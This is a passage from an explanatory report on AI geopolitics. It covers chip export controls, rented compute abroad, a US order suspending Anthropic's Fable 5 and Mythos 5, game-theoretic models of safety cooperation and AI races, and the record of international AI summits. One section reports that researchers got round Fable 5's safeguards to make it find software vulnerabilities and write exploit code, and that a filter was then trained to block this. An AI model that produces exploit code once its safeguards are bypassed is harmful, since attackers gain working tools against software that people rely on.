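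When these pauses were about to run out in November 2026, China extended them by only two months. The pause on rare earths now lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, and the pause on gallium and similar minerals lasts until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that the timing roughly matches the end of the US-China tariff truce. China can therefore bring the threat back quickly if the talks fail.

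### Why few H200 chips reached China

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip now two generations behind the company's best. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials seem to have concluded that selling an older chip would slow China's efforts to make its own without giving up the US lead.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the strict conditions of the rule that followed in January 2026. Nvidia could ship China at most half as many H200 chips as it sold to American customers for use in the United States. Each chip bound for China had to pass through the United States, where it was independently tested and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff.

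China was slow to accept the chips. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy them, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* attributes the delay to guidance from Beijing, which wanted companies to use Chinese chips. Chinese officials also reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had passed through the United States, the detour that had made the sale acceptable to Washington.

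Some chips did arrive later in the year. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 per cent of its revenue. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China and gave no reason. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* notes that Nvidia's Chinese business was under growing scrutiny in the United States. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company had asked to sell Blackwell chips but never got permission.

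### Can Chinese developers manage with Chinese chips?

China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips before the American controls, and set up a large state fund for the industry in 2014. Chinese companies have worked harder on AI chips since 2022, however. Tom's Hardware describes Huawei's Ascend 910C as serviceable for many uses, though slower than Nvidia's chips.

Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a model with 718 billion parameters, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. In January 2026 Zhipu, a Beijing company, said it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei hardware. Large-scale training on Chinese chips is therefore possible, although Huawei had an obvious reason to use its own chips even if doing so was expensive.

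DeepSeek, which could choose between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips. In 2025 it reportedly tried to train a successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, but went back to Nvidia after repeated failures. It kept using Huawei's chips to run finished models. Training is harder than running a model because thousands of chips must work together for weeks, and a fault in a few of them can halt the rest. Running a model takes far fewer chips at a time. China and the United States are therefore likely to use separate hardware for running models before they do so for training the largest ones.

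### Renting American chips abroad

For several years, Chinese companies could rent advanced AI chips that export controls barred them from buying. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of these chips as the controls on China tightened. Malaysia thus became a connector economy for compute, much as Vietnam did for manufactured goods.

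The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented capacity abroad would provide about 24 per cent of China's computing power by the end of that year and 31 per cent by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of the rented capacity was in South-East Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

The following month the US Commerce Department moved to close this route. Its export-control bureau said existing restrictions should not be "circumvented through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length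 of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 would have been nearly three times the limit.

The rule also covers chips already installed if their owner starts renting them out in this way. Providers already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and the requirement also applies to training a model for a Chinese customer, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Separately, certain advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, although subsidiaries of American companies are exempt.

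To show that they did not know of a forbidden use, suppliers must keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers. This lets the US government see who uses AI computing in countries where it has no inspectors.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November if the United States persisted with its restrictions, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, it still extended the suspension of its mineral ban. It may have wanted to protect the trade talks, or it may be waiting to see how strictly the United States applies the rule.

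### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, to defend against cyberattacks.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping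 US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used its export-control powers in this way.

The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order came after the government learned that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned on 1 July. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June.

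Allies reacted angrily. A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, a centrist candidate for the French presidency, and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right called for AI under European control. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had never felt what it was like to "face the kill switch". South Korean media carried similar complaints, for example in Kim's *Mythos Export Controls?* (2026).

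Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, disputes that the order was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He argues that it may have been a legitimate response to a security problem or a clumsy one. The facts mostly support him on the motive, since Washington made no demand of any foreign government and Americans lost access too. But a hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have had the same problem whatever the motive. The order also did little to restrain China, because Anthropic already did not offer its models there, so the foreigners who lost access were mainly in friendly countries.

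Besides the suspension, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that such orders undermine the administration's own plan to sell American AI to the world.

Europe had begun to look for alternatives before the order. The European Commission published a package on technological sovereignty on 3 June, and after the shutdown Fortune reported calls for the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. A shared data centre would protect the members from suddenly losing access to a model, but it would probably still run on Nvidia chips, leaving them dependent on Washington for access to hardware.

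### Do the controls preserve a lead?

Supporters of the controls argue that developers with more and better chips can train better models, so denying chips to China keeps the United States ahead. They also think the United States can trade the controls for concessions. Jensen Huang argued as Nvidia's chief executive that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese competitors, although his company stood to profit from the sales.

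The data on chips suggest that the United States still has a large lead. Chinese companies would have less reason to rent computing power in Malaysia if they could get enough good chips at home. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip, the 910C, in 2026, which would only match the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, though, and Huawei's figure was a plan. Chinese chipmakers were also behind before 2022, so the controls explain only part of the gap.

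The lead in chips doesn't always bring a lead in model capabilities. When Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report, Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same demonstration. Washington had therefore cut its allies off from an ability already available in a Chinese model. Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, ran these tests itself. The tasks were also fairly routine, so the results don't show that any Chinese model matches Mythos 5 at harder cyberattacks.

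Export controls have a mixed record as a source of bargaining power. The truce of November 2025 shows that they can be traded, because the United States delayed its Affiliates Rule and China paused its October rules. But each side mainly got relief from a threat that the other had only just made. Chips have also become a weaker bargaining tool, since Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from a high of 95 per cent to almost nothing by November 2025. China's government has left 600,000 H200s in a Hong Kong warehouse, which shows that it will accept some loss to avoid relying on them.

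When the United States offered H200s, Beijing told companies to hold back and buy Chinese chips. This is evidence against the idea that selling older chips would slow China's own chip programme. Strict controls probably speed up the growth of the Chinese chip industry, but loosening them no longer seems enough to stop it.

### The "Fragmented-AI Trilemma"

*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) examines how political division affects investment in AI. The paper is theoretical and extends a well-known result in economics, usually credited to Robert Mundell, that a country cannot have a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent interest-rate policy all at once.

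They propose that in a divided world no country can achieve these three aims together:

1. **Monetary autonomy.** The central bank sets interest rates for conditions at home and does not manage the exchange rate.
2. **Efficient allocation of AI capital.** Investment in chips, data centres and models goes wherever it is most productive, with no political barriers.
3. **Insulation.** Shocks from international politics cause only limited swings in the country's output.

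Suppose Brazil lets foreign investors fund its data centres freely. A dispute between the United States and China could then lead those investors to pull out. Brazil could block some foreign investment in advance, which would mean giving up the free movement of capital. It could instead use interest rates to steady its currency, but then it could no longer set them to suit its domestic economy.

The model has two large economies, one ahead in AI and one behind. Households in each can invest abroad, but at a cost that rises with political distance, which runs from 0 for full alignment to 1. AI capital accounts for 15 per cent of production, which the paper calls an upper bound. At a distance of 0.3, roughly today's level by the paper's estimate, the model gives a loss of between 0.42 and 1.02 per cent of lifetime consumption. Economies behind in AI lose at least four times as much as those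 ahead. Connector economies gain at first, but almost all of that gain disappears when the split between the blocs becomes extreme.

The proof of the trilemma has a serious weakness. Toledo and Montes-Rojas define insulation as having smaller swings in output than a country would have with no barriers to capital. By that definition, a country with no barriers cannot be insulated, so the second and third aims conflict whatever the central bank does. They also assume that barriers make output less stable, which contradicts their treatment of a country without barriers as the most exposed.

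There is a problem with the numbers too. Their formula for the cost of investing abroad, with their own estimates filled in, is:

cost = 0.0102 × (1 + 0.0513 × political distance)

This cost goes up by about 3 per cent when distance rises from 0.3 to 0.9, but the paper says it nearly quadruples and uses this to explain why losses grow so fast. The figures for extreme fragmentation therefore deserve little weight.

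The model also represents division through prices, but some restrictions can't be overcome by paying more. A Chinese company can't legally buy Nvidia's newest chips at any price, and foreign users who lost access to Fable 5 couldn't pay to restore it. The more general idea that countries without their own AI industry have the most to lose from division is plausible even without the model, because these countries have to import almost everything in the table of chokepoints.

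### Data laws and incompatible standards

Governments can keep data within their borders, even though data has no single hub like ASML. Data localisation laws require companies to store or process certain data in the country where they collected it. China has required this of operators of critical infrastructure since 2017, and Russia has had a broad rule for its citizens' personal data since 2015. In 2025 the United States, which had long opposed such laws, began restricting transfers of sensitive personal data to China and a few other countries.

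These laws probably affect specialised systems more than general chatbots, which learn largely from public text. A company that wants to train a model to detect rare cancers may need scans from many countries, because no single country has enough cases. It can sometimes train the model at each hospital and combine the results, so the scans never leave, but this is slower and harder to check. The same laws could obstruct safety work. If a medical model harmed patients in Shanghai, investigators elsewhere might be unable to see the records that would explain why.

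Differences in technical standards and regulation add further costs. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) cites datasets of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI and more than 200 American state and federal laws and regulations. It reports that companies are unsure which rules to follow and whom to hire to check that they comply. The European Union has a single AI law that sorts systems by risk, whereas the United States had no federal law on language models when the paper was written and left much to the states. China requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment that covers political content, so a developer could not satisfy it with a European safety certificate.

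Much of this confusion has little to do with rival blocs. AI rules differ between Colorado and California, which are in the same country, and between the United States and the European Union, which are allies. Even if Washington and Beijing settled their disputes, a developer would still face most of these rules. However, incompatible standards make division harder to reverse, because a company that has built separate versions of a product for two markets has less to gain from a common rule.

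### Chip supply as a means of enforcement

A shared chip supply could in principle help enforce an agreement on AI. Suppose governments agreed that nobody may train a model above a certain size without outside testing, and that chip makers must refuse to supply anyone who breaks this rule. If every developer bought chips made by TSMC, a company that broke the rule could not expand or replace its hardware. Once a Chinese developer can buy chips of similar quality from Huawei, cutting off its supply works only if the Chinese government takes part.

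The change is gradual. If the Institute for Progress is right, the United States could cut China's computing power by up to a quarter by ending all Chinese rentals of chips abroad. That would be a heavy loss, but it would not stop a developer that the Chinese government wanted to protect, since the government could give it priority for the remaining chips. Nvidia chips already in China would also keep working until they wore out.

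It is less clear how much AI governance would lose. The United States has mostly used its control of chips to slow a rival and prevent smuggling, as with the conditions it set for the Gulf states. Under the rule of November 2026, whether a customer needs a licence depends on who it is and how much computing power it uses. A careful Chinese laboratory therefore faces limits that a careless American one does not. This gives Chinese officials little reason to see chip controls as a neutral way to enforce safety, and they might object even to sensible safety conditions added later.

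Enforcement would still be possible with two separate chip supplies. The United States and China could each police its own chip makers, and if both wanted a limit on training, they could impose it on nearly everyone. Checks built into the chips would also need both governments' consent. With two supplies, however, either government could end the arrangement by supplying a developer that the other had refused.

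Other countries would also gain a choice of supplier. A Malaysian data centre that could not get a US licence, or did not want to hand over its customer records, could buy from Huawei instead. For now, Huawei probably has few chips to export, because buyers in China take most of what it makes.

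## Why does the number of blocs affect cooperation?

Governments generally find it harder to cooperate on AI safety as the number of independent blocs rises, because each bloc bears a smaller share of the harm its own AI could do. In simple models, though, going from three blocs to four can matter more than going from ten to two hundred. Having only two blocs can also hinder cooperation, because each may treat the other's gain as its own loss.

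### A shared benefit with private costs

If a company in Shenzhen spends six months making sure its new model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, people in Lagos and Lima are safer too. But the delay sets back the company and its country. Economists call this kind of safety a public good, because nobody can stop other people from benefiting from it. Each country is tempted to leave the work to others, which is known as free riding.

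An invented example shows why the number of blocs matters. Suppose the world has n equal blocs and would lose 100 units from AI development if none of them showed restraint, such as longer testing or slower training of larger models. Full restraint would prevent the whole loss and cost 32 units, so the world as a whole would gain from it. The blocs share the loss and the cost equally, and each bloc's restraint removes 1/n of the loss.

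A bloc that restrains itself therefore prevents 100/n units of harm, but it keeps only 1/n of that benefit because the rest goes to the other blocs:

benefit to the bloc = 100/n²

cost to the bloc = 32/n

With three blocs, the benefit to each bloc of restraining itself is 11.1 and the cost is 10.7, so each does so without a treaty. With four blocs, the benefit is 6.25 and the cost is 8, so none does. This is because each bloc receives a quarter of the benefit of its own restraint instead of a third, not because any bloc has become more reckless.

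The number of blocs at which full restraint stops being worthwhile depends on the size of the sacrifice, which is an invented figure. Full restraint would still be worthwhile with four blocs if it meant giving up 20 units, but not even with two if it meant giving up 60.

### How many blocs would sign a treaty?

Blocs that won't restrain themselves alone may still agree to do so together. With ten blocs, each bloc that restrains itself loses 3.2 units and gives every bloc, including itself, 1 unit. Three blocs that restrained themselves together would each receive 3 units, less than the 3.2 they lose, but four would each receive 4 and gain 0.8 overall.

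A fifth bloc does better by staying out of a coalition of four. As a member it would receive 5 units and give up 3.2, for a net gain of 1.8, but as an outsider it receives 4 and gives up nothing. None of the four members would gain by leaving either, because the other three would then stop cooperating and the bloc that left would lose its net gain of 0.8. Only a coalition of four is stable, and it produces a net gain of 27.2 units for the world, compared with 68 if all ten blocs took part.

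An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it even though no higher authority can compel them to. Economists usually test for this by asking whether any member wants to leave and whether any outsider wants to join. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) traces the test to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels.

*A Theory of International Cooperation*, by the economist Scott Barrett (1998), applies the idea to treaties. It shows that when countries are identical and each either cooperates or doesn't, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above c/d, where c is what a country gives up by cooperating and d is what each member gains when one more country cooperates. In the ten-bloc example, c/d is 3.2, which gives four members. The table shows the results of the same rule for other numbers of blocs.

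| Number of blocs | Benefit to a bloc of its own restraint | Cost to the bloc | Blocs that restrain themselves | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 16 | 2, without a treaty | 100% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 10.7 | 3, without a treaty | 100% |
| 4 | 6.25 | 8 | 2, by treaty | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 4, by treaty | 40% |
| 200 | 0.0025 | 0.16 | 65, by treaty | 32.5% |

Cooperation suffers most when the number of blocs rises from three to four. As the number rises further, the share of harm prevented settles at about a third. But a treaty among 65 of 200 states would be fragile, since each member would gain only 0.0025 units from it. If the costs turned out slightly higher than expected, the members would do better to give up.

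Barrett also finds that treaties attract the most members when there is least to gain. If full restraint cost 95 units instead of 32, all ten blocs would sign, because the treaty would collapse if any of them left. But the world would gain only 5 units.

If a harm is very large, blocs may restrain themselves even without a treaty. With a loss of 400 units, each of the ten blocs would avoid 4 units of loss through its own restraint and give up 3.2, so all ten would restrain themselves. Barrett thinks industrial countries were in this position with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Free riding is therefore worst for harms that are large for the world but not large enough for any one bloc to act alone. AI's risks may be above that range if the people most worried about them are right, but governments would act alone only if they believed this.

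### Can members punish a cheat?

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so they could punish a country that breaks an agreement. Barrett doubts that this helps large groups. Suppose all ten blocs restrain themselves and one cheats for a year. To punish it, the other nine could drop their restraint for a year while the cheat makes amends by restraining itself. Each of the nine would gain 1 unit that year, compared with 6.8 if they forgave the cheat and all ten cooperated. They would rather forgive, so the threat isn't believable. In an agreement among only four blocs, each of the others would gain 1 unit by punishing the cheat and only 0.8 by forgiving it, so the threat works.

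This result depends on governments always renegotiating when all of them would gain. A real government might instead punish a cheat out of anger or to protect its reputation. Treaties can also use other penalties, such as trade restrictions on outsiders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI, suggests that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier because countries would have more future benefits to lose, though its model does not include them.

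Many treaties take effect only once a minimum number of countries have joined. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice) finds that a clause setting this minimum can hold together a group that would otherwise lose members to free riding. In the ten-bloc example, a clause that required all ten to join would give each bloc a choice between 6.8 units and nothing. But if nine had signed and the tenth refused, the nine would gain 5.8 each by going ahead without it. The tenth might therefore hold out, expecting them to drop the clause.

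The stable number of signatories also changes if countries can choose how much to do. In an example by Barrett on the website of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, ten countries choose how much pollution to cut, and only three sign. Their treaty raises total benefits from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. With other assumptions about costs and benefits, anywhere from none to all of the countries would sign. The exact number four therefore means little for AI. The more reliable finding is that treaties achieve little when many countries share a problem and each has a strong reason to free ride.

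Rival blocs might sign separate treaties, one centred on the United States and one on China. Each treaty would have to be stable by itself and give its members no reason to switch to the other. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that Barrett's result still holds with two treaties when there are many countries.

### When one defector can cause all the harm

So far we have assumed that each bloc that restrains itself reduces the harm by the same amount. Some AI dangers may not work this way. If one developer could release a system that nobody can control, a single defector could cause all of the harm, however careful everyone else was.

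Suppose each party independently complies with probability 0.95. The chance that all comply is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of parties, which gives 0.90 for two parties, 0.81 for four and 0.60 for ten. The difference between four and ten parties, which hardly mattered in the table, is large here. To raise the figure for ten parties to 0.90, each would have to comply with probability of about 0.99.

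The incentives change too. If the other nine blocs comply, the tenth can prevent the entire loss by restraining itself. It would give up 3.2 units to avoid a 10-unit share of that loss, so it has no reason to free ride. But if any other bloc defects, the tenth bloc's restraint achieves nothing. It should therefore restrain itself only if it thinks the chance that all the others will comply is above 32 per cent. If it trusts each of them to comply with probability 0.95, that chance is 63 per cent and it should join in. At 0.85, the chance is only 23 per cent and it should not.

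For this kind of danger, verifying compliance may therefore matter more than punishing free riders. The calculation is rough because it assumes the probabilities are independent, and a bloc that suspects another of cheating may well start to cheat too.

### A race to build the most powerful AI

The blocs in these examples don't care who builds the most powerful AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that do care. The teams could be companies, countries or blocs.

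Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, every team suffers a disaster. When µ is high, capability affects who wins the race more than skipping precautions does.

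A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, all the teams choose the same level of safety. A small cut in safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning. It also makes the team's AI more dangerous, but that matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The choice that balances these effects gives:

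risk of disaster = 1 − µ/(e × n)

The risk is zero if µ is at least e × n. Otherwise, the risk rises with the number of teams, because each team is less likely to be the one whose AI causes the disaster and so has less reason to be careful.

Armstrong and colleagues repeat the calculation for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with µ set to 2 and enmity set to its maximum of 1.

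| What teams know | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams | Risk with 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 82% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 82% |

These percentages show how the parts of the model interact. They are not forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or e for real AI developers. Halving enmity to 0.5 cuts the risk for five uninformed teams from 60 to 20 per cent, whereas giving those teams information raises it only from 60 to 67 per cent. With two teams, information has a much larger effect.

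Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race riskier in this example because the leader can see how close the runner-up is. It takes full precautions if it is far ahead and fewer if its lead is small. With more teams, the gap between the top two tends to be smaller.

More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take the most risks. When skill matters much more than corner-cutting, extra teams make it less likely that a weak one wins. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

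The conclusion that information does harm depends partly on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* drops this assumption and finds that information can either raise or lower the risk. States compete less when they learn that one is far ahead. The study also finds that races are usually less dangerous when a small lead matters less. This matters for AI governance because joint testing could reveal how far ahead a country is.

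### Do more competitors always make a race more dangerous?

Economists disagree about whether having more blocs helps or hurts cooperation, and sometimes the same economist has reached opposite conclusions in different papers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies put a larger share into speed, and the risk of disaster rises.

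When there are more than a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a disaster would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. If one company could convincingly commit to going slower, the others should slow down too.

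Yet *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents an earlier model in which extra competitors make everyone less reckless. In that model, disaster becomes possible once someone's activity passes an unknown threshold, and the most reckless competitor determines how much risk all of them take. The important step is from one competitor to two. The two models represent danger differently, and it isn't clear which is closer to AI, so the claim that more developers always mean more risk is less certain than it sounds.

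*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that even the risk of a very large shared catastrophe would not deter developers from racing. A disaster would hurt a developer equally whether it or its rival deployed first, so the size of the disaster does not affect how long the developer chooses to wait. In the ten-bloc example, by contrast, each bloc could reduce the danger by its own restraint, so a large enough loss made every bloc act alone.

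### Why two blocs may trust each other least

Some governments care less about how much they gain than about whether a rival gains more. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains. It could easily affect cooperation on AI, because a lead in AI may also be a military lead.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern about relative gains makes cooperation harder between two states but matters much less when there are more. For example, suppose a joint safety project would give one bloc 6 units and another 4, and each compares its gain with the average gain of all other blocs. If there are only two blocs, the second falls behind by 2 and refuses. If there are ten and the other eight gain nothing, the second bloc's rivals gain 0.67 on average, so it comes out 3.3 ahead and accepts.

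The result changes if the second bloc compares itself with only one rival. The United States probably worries about China's progress in AI far more than Brazil's, so Brazil's presence would do little to ease the problem. Snidal accepts that relative gains may still affect cooperation when a few states matter most. Joseph Grieco objected in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the argument he claimed to refute.

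Blocs have the least reason to free ride when there are only two of them, but they may also fear each other most. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an AI agreement between two blocs and argues that they are more likely to keep it if it greatly reduces the probability of catastrophe. But they may abandon it if either could suddenly break the rules and gain a decisive lead.

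### Few blocs or nearly 200 states?

Regionalisation could make agreement easier if it reduces the number of parties. In the free-riding example, 200 states prevent about a third of the harm, whereas three blocs that each act as one prevent all of it. Fewer parties also need fewer checks. If every party inspected every other, ten parties would need 45 two-way inspection arrangements, while three would need three. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) similarly predicts that violations will be easier to notice when there are few AI labs, but points out that each deal would still take time and money to set up and verify.

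Trade blocs do not necessarily negotiate as one. The European Union does so on trade, but the 43 countries that Bonadio and colleagues place in the US bloc include India and Japan, which have no common AI policy. Even if the US and China blocs each negotiated as one, the 98 unaligned countries would bring the total to 100 parties. Members of a bloc would also have to agree among themselves first, and one of them might block a deal that the rest wanted.

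The decline of a leading power makes cooperation harder. If one country built all the frontier models, its government could limit them without any other country's agreement. Once a second country can build them, both must agree to the limits, and a third country would add another possible veto. Political scientists use the term "hegemonic stability" for the idea that a dominant state can sustain cooperation. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) traces this idea to the economist Mancur Olson's work on public goods.

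Whether regionalisation helps cooperation depends on how the world was organised before and what the agreement covers. A limit on training frontier models needs the consent of the few countries that can build them, so the rise of a new AI power would make agreement harder. Rules on how hospitals or banks use AI concern almost every state, so blocs whose members act together could greatly reduce the negotiation needed.

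### Companies, unequal blocs and disagreement about danger

Companies build most frontier models, even though governments sign the treaties. If two blocs each contain three competing developers and neither government restrains them, the race has six teams instead of two. In the race model with no information, µ at 2 and maximum enmity, that raises the risk from zero to 67 per cent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Many of them were probably too small to build a frontier model today, but the count shows that developers can far outnumber blocs.

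Real blocs also differ in size. In the free-riding example, a bloc restrains itself without a treaty if it would bear more than 32 per cent of the harm. Suppose two of ten blocs each build 40 per cent of the world's AI and would each suffer 40 per cent of the harm. Both would restrain themselves, which would prevent 80 per cent of the total harm, twice as much as the treaty among ten equal blocs prevents. But a bloc that built 60 per cent of the AI and would suffer only 20 per cent of the harm would spare itself 12 units of harm by restraining itself and give up 19.2 units. The United States may be closer to this case, because it builds many of the most capable models but produces only about 15 per cent of world output at purchasing power parity.

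*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of rivalry over risky technologies such as AI, finds that a lagging country's willingness to take risks depends on how hostile the rivalry is and how capable the country is. If the rivalry is only moderate, or the country is not very capable, it doesn't use the technology until it catches up.

The models also assume that everyone agrees how dangerous AI is. With three blocs, each restrains itself only if it expects a world loss of more than 96 units. A bloc that expected a loss of 90 would not, and one that expected less than 32 wouldn't want full restraint even if it trusted everyone to comply. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that racing is each country's best choice whatever its rivals do. It argues that racing raises the risk of disaster and encourages rivals to race. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* likewise argues that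 the right choice depends on how likely one thinks catastrophe is.

New evidence about the danger could therefore matter as much as a change in the number of blocs. If the four blocs in the first example expected a loss of 130 units instead of 100, they would all restrain themselves without a treaty. Evidence that AI was safer than they had thought would make them less willing to do so.

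## What has happened to international AI institutions?

Since 2023, the number of countries signing joint statements about AI has nearly tripled. But the statements are not binding, and their focus has moved from catastrophic risks towards access and growth. The United States and China have each built a coalition. More than half of the world's countries belong to neither, and Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both. Neither coalition tests models or limits their training.

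### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The participants declared that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and backed the shared research that became the International AI Safety Report.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers agreed to work out when an AI system's risks become severe. China attended but did not sign their statement. However, the Beijing company Zhipu joined 15 other developers in promising not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit set in advance.

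France called the third summit, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) focuses on the public interest and digital divides. The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada includes China, India and Kazakhstan. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for almost opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, whereas the British government thought the statement did too little about national security.

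The United States signed a non-binding declaration alongside China, Russia and Iran in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the news site MeriTalk. The United States and Iran were at war about a week later. The declaration's seven "pillars" include economic growth, AI for science and wider access to AI resources, and it leaves safety measures voluntary.

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China |
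|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed |

The two powers have therefore not moved steadily apart, at least in their formal positions. But signing the New Delhi declaration required almost nothing of governments, so the long list of signatories is weak evidence of cooperation. Barrett's models of treaties support this, since in them the agreements that attract the most members tend to achieve the least.

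### The two UN bodies

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two permanent bodies for AI. One of these, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. Each year they publish a summary of existing research on AI's risks, benefits and effects. They are not allowed to recommend particular policies, and their mandate excludes military AI.

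The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and researchers compare their approaches. Its chairs summarise the discussion, but participants do not negotiate a treaty. The UN scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI was also due in July 2026.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, and one of its diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority. American opposition could matter if the experts needed unpublished test results from American companies.

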